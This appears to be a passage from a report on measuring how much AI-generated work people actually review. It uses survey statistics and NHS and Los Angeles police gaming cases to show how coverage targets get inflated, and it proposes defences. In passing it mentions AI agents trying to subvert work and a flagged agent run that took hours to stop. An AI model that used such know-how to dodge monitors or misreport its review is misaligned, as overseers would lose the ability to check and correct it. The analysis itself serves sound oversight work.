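Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier on code from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old. Anyone using it on code from late 2026 would first need to test it on the output of current models and on recent code that people had definitely written without AI, which is getting harder to find. The 2018 code is certainly human, but people who work with AI every day may have begun to write differently.

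### Reporting coverage as a range

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar gap in their denominators. A response rate is the share of eligible people or households in a sample who complete an interview. If nobody answers a telephone number, researchers often can't tell whether it belongs to a household, which would be eligible, or to an empty office, which would not. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) therefore defines several response rates. Dutwin and Buskirk (2016), in *October 4 Webinar Handouts for participants*, write out the one called Response Rate 3, which in simplified form is

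Response rate = interviews ÷ (units known to be eligible + e × units of unknown eligibility)

Here e is the estimated share of units of unknown eligibility that are in fact eligible. With 500 interviews, 800 units known to be eligible and 400 of unknown eligibility, the response rate is 42% if e is 1, 50% if e is 0.5 and 62.5% if e is 0. AAPOR calls the rate Response Rate 1 when e is 1 and Response Rate 5 when e is 0.

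The insurer could do the same. Suppose its staff settle another 300 claims by hand in the same week, and nobody knows how many of their letters a chatbot wrote. A supervisor reads 90 of the 300. Letting e be the share that a chatbot wrote, coverage of all AI-written letters is

Coverage = (100 + e × 90) ÷ (200 + e × 300)

The 90 is there because the supervisor may have inspected AI work without knowing it, whereas a survey researcher can't have interviewed a household of unknown eligibility. The formula assumes she was as likely to read a chatbot's letter as a person's. If the insurer counts only reviews in which the supervisor knew the work was AI's, it should leave out the 90.

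| Share of staff letters a chatbot wrote | AI-written letters | Coverage without the supervisor's reading | Coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 275 | 36% | 45% |
| 100% | 500 | 20% | 38% |

The insurer could report that people knowingly reviewed between 20% and 50% of its AI-written letters, with a best estimate of 36%. It would need to justify the best estimate. AAPOR's *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (2025) notes that different assumptions about e may significantly change the final rate. The US Census Bureau's *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates* allows survey staff to use e only if they have a defensible basis for it and state that basis.

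Survey researchers often estimate e by assuming that the unknown units resemble the known ones. That would be absurd for the insurer, which knows the origin only of its agent's letters and would therefore get an e of 100%. The Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *NWAF Social Indicators Survey, Sept.-Dec. 2003 AAPOR Outcome Rate Documentation* mentions another approach, a special study that follows up unknown cases. The insurer could pick 60 staff letters at random and ask the handlers how they wrote them, guaranteeing that nobody will face consequences. If the handlers said a chatbot wrote 15 of them, e would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 38%. Some handlers would still lie, so the true share could well be higher.

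### Whether mandatory disclosure would help

A simpler solution might be to require everyone to disclose AI use. The argument for this is that many people are unsure of the rules, and with a clear duty, at least those willing to comply would disclose. He and Bu think journal policies may be moving some researchers towards disclosure, since the disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cautions that their analysis doesn't show that the policies caused the increase.

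He and Bu's own figures give some reason for doubt. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If both kinds of journal contributed papers in proportion to their numbers, authors were no more likely to disclose when the journal asked them to. However, many of the policies were new, and the sample is small.

The opposite worry is that strict rules lead people to hide their AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI admitted to using AI in ways such as uploading company information to public tools or breaking AI rules. The figure was 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers conclude that bans may be ineffective. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because employees without a policy have fewer AI rules to break, and employers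 may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI. A disclosure rule is milder than a ban, but in the trust experiments, people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less.

Reported coverage is a poor guide to whether such a rule is working, and a manager who relies on it could abandon a rule that works or keep one that fails. In the company with 1,000 AI reports, suppose the rule works and the hidden share falls from 40% to 10%. If colleagues still inspect 480 reports, but 900 are now recorded, reported coverage drops from 80% to 53%. Suppose instead that the rule frightens people and the hidden share rises to 60%. If colleagues inspect 320 of the 400 recorded reports, the company still reports 80% coverage, although the lower bound on true coverage has fallen from 48% to 32%.

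A disclosure rule would probably do little by itself, but it would do more if disclosure were easy and carried little risk. Employers could keep records of AI use separate from performance reviews, so that the person who counts AI work isn't the person who decides on promotions. They could also offer tools good enough that people don't need their own. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and only 42% used tools from their employer. If the insurer gave its claims handlers a chatbot that logged every draft, the handler with the phone might use it because it already had the customer's file open. Her letters would then be included in the denominator without her having to report them.

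## Meeting a coverage target by redefining the unit

Adding the handler's letters to the denominator would make the insurer's coverage figure more accurate, but if nobody reads those letters, it would also lower the figure and make a coverage target harder to meet. Suppose the insurer's regulator wants people to inspect 90% of the agent's work, and the employee still reads 100 of the 200 letters and 4 complete logs.

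The more work the target requires, the more tempting it is to redefine the figure, because changing the definition takes almost no work. If reading the letter is enough, she has to read 80 more letters, which takes 100 minutes a week. If she has to read the complete log, she has to read 176 more logs, which takes about 180 hours, a week's work for four or five people.

### Five ways to reach 90%

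Each change in this table takes the insurer from 50% of letters to at least 90% without anyone reading another word.

| Change | Inspected | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Count bundles of four letters, and accept a bundle if she has read any letter in it | About 47 | 50 | 94% |
| Count nine sections in each letter she read, but count each unread letter once | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
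| Leave out 90 windscreen claims as "low-risk" (she read 1 of those letters) | 99 | 110 | 90% |
| Record 89 unread letters as a claims handler's own work | 100 | 111 | 90% |
| Count a second AI model's check of 80 unread letters | 180 | 200 | 90% |

Bundling raises the reported coverage because she reads letters at random, so she misses all four letters in only about 6% of bundles. Splitting raises it only if the insurer splits the letters she has read and not the others. A software team could do this unintentionally by splitting the changes it plans to review and merging the rest whole.

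Leaving out a category raises coverage only if people review that category less than the rest. People usually do review low-risk work less, often for good reason. "Internal" work is another convenient category to leave out. For example, an AI company could exclude the scripts its agents run once and delete, which few people read. The insurer could also count reading a weekly AI-written digest, with one line on each claim, as reviewing those claims. If the employee already reads the digest, coverage rises to 100%.

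The insurer can also combine smaller changes, which are harder to notice. If it excludes 30 unread windscreen letters from the total, excludes 20 other unread letters by recording them as human work, and counts AI checks of 35 more as reviews, it can report 135 of 150, or 90%. None of the three changes would raise coverage above 68% by itself.

As of early December 2026, no company has been proven to have met a target for AI review coverage in any of these ways. Auditors have found close equivalents in public services, which have worked under numerical targets for much longer.

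### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the English National Health Service (NHS) published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Chief executives of trusts that missed a few key targets risked losing their jobs. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared reported performance before and after the ratings began and, where data were available, with Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

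In England, the reported number of patients waiting more than a year for a first planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Long waits became more common in Wales and Northern Ireland from 2001 to 2003.

A longer article, Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), collects the evidence of gaming. It defines gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. Several of the cases resemble the insurer's options:

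- Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In a third of the trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also disagreed about the population, classing anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening.
- Hospitals had 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient. One response was to move trolleys into hallways and count them as beds.
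- Nine trusts made improper changes to their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some junior staff were following established but incorrect procedures, while other changes looked like deliberate manipulation. In five of the nine cases, the changes came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

The most harmful case was at eye clinics in Bristol, and it involved no false records. The clinics met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The insurer would make the same kind of mistake if it met a target for letters by taking the employee off the logs.

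It is hard to tell how much of the reported improvement was real. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. But the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending, concluded from spot checks at 55 trusts that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. Bevan and Hood don't claim to know how much gaming contributed, and they would keep targets but audit the data properly. Bevan had helped to develop the ratings, which makes his criticism more credible.

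### Scottish patients recorded as unavailable

A scandal at NHS Lothian, a Scottish health board, is the closest parallel to leaving work out of the population. Under Scottish rules, waiting times excluded periods when a patient was unavailable for treatment. BBC News' *Thousands affected by NHS Lothian waiting times cover-up* reports that the board offered patients treatment in England at short notice and marked them as unavailable if they did not travel. At least 7,000 patients waited longer than they should have. According to Public Finance's *Audit Scotland urges NHS waiting time overhaul*, the board entered false periods of unavailability from April to December 2011 to appear to meet its targets.

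Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, then examined the whole country. Boards had recorded 11% of inpatients as "socially unavailable" in June 2008 and 31% in June 2011. Officially, 3% of inpatients had waited more than nine weeks in the quarter ending June 2011. The figure was 23% when waits included the time that boards had left out by recording patients as unavailable or resetting their waiting-time clocks.

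The auditors found improper use of the code in only a small number of cases, and some patients had presumably asked to wait, so the whole difference should not be treated as manipulation. But someone who saw only the 3% could not have known how much that figure depended on the exclusions.

### Gaming, honest redefinition and drift

A company is gaming its coverage figure if someone changes how it counts in order to meet the target. A redefinition is honest if someone makes it for another reason and discloses it. The unit can also drift without anyone deciding to change it, as when pull requests gradually get longer.

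GitHub's *The executive's guide* advises teams to keep changes small, because AI can make pull requests too large to review effectively. A team that follows this advice may report higher coverage and also review its code better. A Google Cloud team says it approves pull requests on the condition that their tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays between time zones. The team also gives reviewers an AI-written account of each change. It is open about both practices and has sensible reasons for them, but a count of its approvals wouldn't show how much code the reviewers had read.

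According to Audit Scotland's *Management and scrutiny of NHS waiting lists have to improve*, use of the unavailability code rose as waiting-time targets got shorter. It started to fall at the end of 2011, around the time the manipulation at NHS Lothian came to light. The timing looks suspicious, but the auditors could not establish the reasons because patient records contained too little evidence. The insurer could avoid this uncertainty by recording who changed a definition, when and why.

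Results that cluster just inside a target are also suspicious. Ambulance response times normally tail off smoothly, but some trusts reported a spike at the eight-minute target and very few times just above it.

The direction of the errors can also help, although it is easy to misread. LAist (2014) cites the criminologist Eli Silverman's view that if misclassified crimes in Los Angeles were mostly human error, there would be mistakes in both directions. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015) allows a test of this. The commission's inspector general sampled 3,856 reports that police had classed as lesser crimes, mostly from 2008 to 2014, and estimated that about 3,700 such crimes a year were really aggravated assaults, the most serious kind. Including them would have raised the reported number of aggravated assaults by about 36%.

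Police audits found that about 6% of reported aggravated assaults, roughly 600 a year, should have been in a lesser category. There were six times as many errors that made crime look less serious as errors that made it look more serious. But police recorded three to four times as many simple assaults as aggravated ones, so there were more opportunities to understate a crime's seriousness. The error rates were much closer, at 9% of simple assaults and 6% of aggravated ones. Anyone applying Silverman's test should compare rates instead of counts.

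The inspector general attributed most of the errors to systemic problems, such as unclear guidance from the FBI and computer codes that didn't match the FBI's categories. That seems right, since the error rate was much the same every year and over a third of the misclassified cases involved strangling someone or brandishing a weapon, which the department generally classified wrongly. But steady pressure to keep crime figures down could also produce a steady error rate.

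The insurer would learn more from a run of changes than from a single one. If honest redefinitions are as likely to lower coverage as to raise it, the chance that five in a row raise it is about 3%.

### What each defence would catch

Five reporting rules would make these changes harder to hide. The table shows which ones each rule would expose.

| Defence | Larger bundles | Splitting | Leaving work out | Relabelling as human | Counting AI checks |
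|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish coverage in two units of different size | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Freeze definitions and restate past figures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Compare the population with independent totals | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| List exclusions | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Have outsiders draw the sample | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Publishing coverage in two units is the easiest safeguard. The employee read 40,000 of the 80,000 tokens in the letters, so token coverage is 50% whether the insurer counts letters, bundles or sections. A reader who saw 94% unit coverage beside 50% token coverage would ask why they differ. When the insurer has split letters into sections, the covariance identity explains the gap, since the reviewed units are now much smaller than the unreviewed ones. But leaving unread letters out of the denominator raises both figures,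 and so does counting AI checks as review.

Restating past figures shows whether an improvement is real. If the insurer switches to bundles in June and recalculates May in the same way, May's coverage will also be about 94%. The Los Angeles police generally didn't correct past figures they had sent to the FBI. After the department retrained its staff, the shortfall in reported aggravated assaults fell from about 36% to 18% in early 2015. Even if the true number of assaults had stayed the same, better recording would have raised the reported number by about 15%.

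A frozen definition doesn't help if it was poor from the start, or if staff gradually put more claims into an existing "low-risk" category. Bevan and Hood also warn that specifying a target completely almost invites gaming, and they suggest making the assessment less predictable. The insurer can publish its definition and still do this by not revealing which letters an outsider will check.

Bills can reveal work missing from the reported count. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to track their computing use meticulously to manage costs. If the insurer pays its AI supplier a fixed price per claim, a bill for 200 claims and a reported population of 111 would leave 89 claims unexplained. Suppliers often charge by the token, which would make the comparison less exact.

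A list of exclusions adds to the population statement the size and coverage of everything the insurer left out. If it lists "90 windscreen claims, 1 letter read", anyone can work out the original 50%. Scotland adopted a version of this after the scandal. Audit Scotland reported in December 2013 that new codes let boards record when patients were unavailable because they had chosen to be seen locally or by a particular consultant. These reasons accounted for 41% of non-medical unavailability. The insurer's list would omit any letter it had relabelled as human work, because the insurer would not consider that an exclusion.

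An outside sample is the strongest defence but the most expensive. Suppose an auditor draws 60 of the 200 letters from the mail server and asks for evidence that a person read each one. She will find evidence for about 30, which puts coverage between roughly 39% and 61% with 95% confidence, well below 90%. She may still have trouble with relabelled letters if the only evidence of who wrote them is the handler's word.

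The insurer must not choose the list she samples from. The police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMIC) examined over 8,000 crime reports that the public had made to the police. According to its report *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes, a rate equivalent to more than 800,000 a year. The inspectors would have missed the unrecorded crimes if they had sampled only recorded ones.

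### Oversight measures other than coverage

A regulator could also ask for a measure that doesn't depend on how the insurer divides up the work. Chan and colleagues propose several such measures for AI research, and some would also work for the insurer.

One measure is the time people spend on review, which software could track automatically. The employee spends about six hours a week reviewing letters and logs, and that wouldn't change if the insurer counted bundles or left out windscreen claims. But time is a poor guide to attention, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It also means little unless the amount of work is known, because six hours might be reasonable for 200 claims but useless for 20,000.

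Another is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. The insurer's list might show that its agent can pay any claim it accepts, which the percentage of letters reviewed would not show. But the list describes policy, and in practice managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without checking them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest surveying staff about AI's part in high-stakes decisions and counting incidents in which AI systems try to subvert their work. The survey answers would be subjective, and staff may have reasons to understate AI's role. A low incident count could mean that the agents behave well or that nobody notices when they don't. Recording defects by the kind of review each piece of work received would be more informative, but the results would again depend on how review is defined. Chan and colleagues note that one company's "human review" could be a quick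 glance and another's a detailed audit. Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to corroborate them.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A coverage figure would count this as one reviewed run and would not show the delay.

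The measure would also show when reviewers can't keep up. At Anthropic's rate of 50 reviews a week, people would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from one incident, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency. A company could still make its average look better by leaving out unresolved flags. If 90 flags each take people an hour to resolve and another 10 are still open after a week, the average for resolved flags is one hour. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person, which would stop a company from meeting a time limit by handing the reviews to AI.

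The time measure covers only problems a monitor has flagged, so Pistillo and colleagues would use it alongside their planted-flaw tests, which also count what the monitors miss.

### Whether planted flaws avoid the problem

Suppose an outsider picks 50 of the week's 200 logs at random and replaces each with a copy that has a changed date. The employee reads 4 logs and catches 80% of the flaws in what she reads, so on average she misses about 98% of the changed dates. That percentage is the same whether the insurer reports coverage of 50%, 90% or 94%.

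AI checks would count only if they worked. If a monitor caught 60% of the flaws and the employee was as likely as before to catch each of the rest, about 39% of all flaws would get past both. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the monitor, so the insurer should also publish the employee's own miss rate. Otherwise, the combined figure could look good even after people had stopped reviewing.

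Planted flaws need a unit and a population too, because somebody has to decide what counts as one flaw and where to put it. If the insurer planted flaws only in the 4 logs the employee reads, she would miss 20% instead of 98%. The insurer could also choose easy flaws. If she catches 90% of misspelt names and 10% of changed dates, a test with 90 misspelt names and 10 changed dates gives a detection rate of 82%, while a test with 50 of each gives 50%.

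This is correct, so a company shouldn't design its own test. But a miss rate is still harder to manipulate than coverage. An outsider can choose the flaws and place them at random before anyone reviews the work. Relabelling a letter or bundling it with three others afterwards doesn't change whether anyone found the flaw in it. The outsider can also report each type of flaw separately, so that good results on easy flaws don't hide misses on hard ones.

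The reply is weaker on population. The outsider can plant flaws in the windscreen claims even if the insurer calls them low-risk, provided she works from a complete list, but she can't plant one in a letter that a handler drafts with a chatbot on a personal phone.
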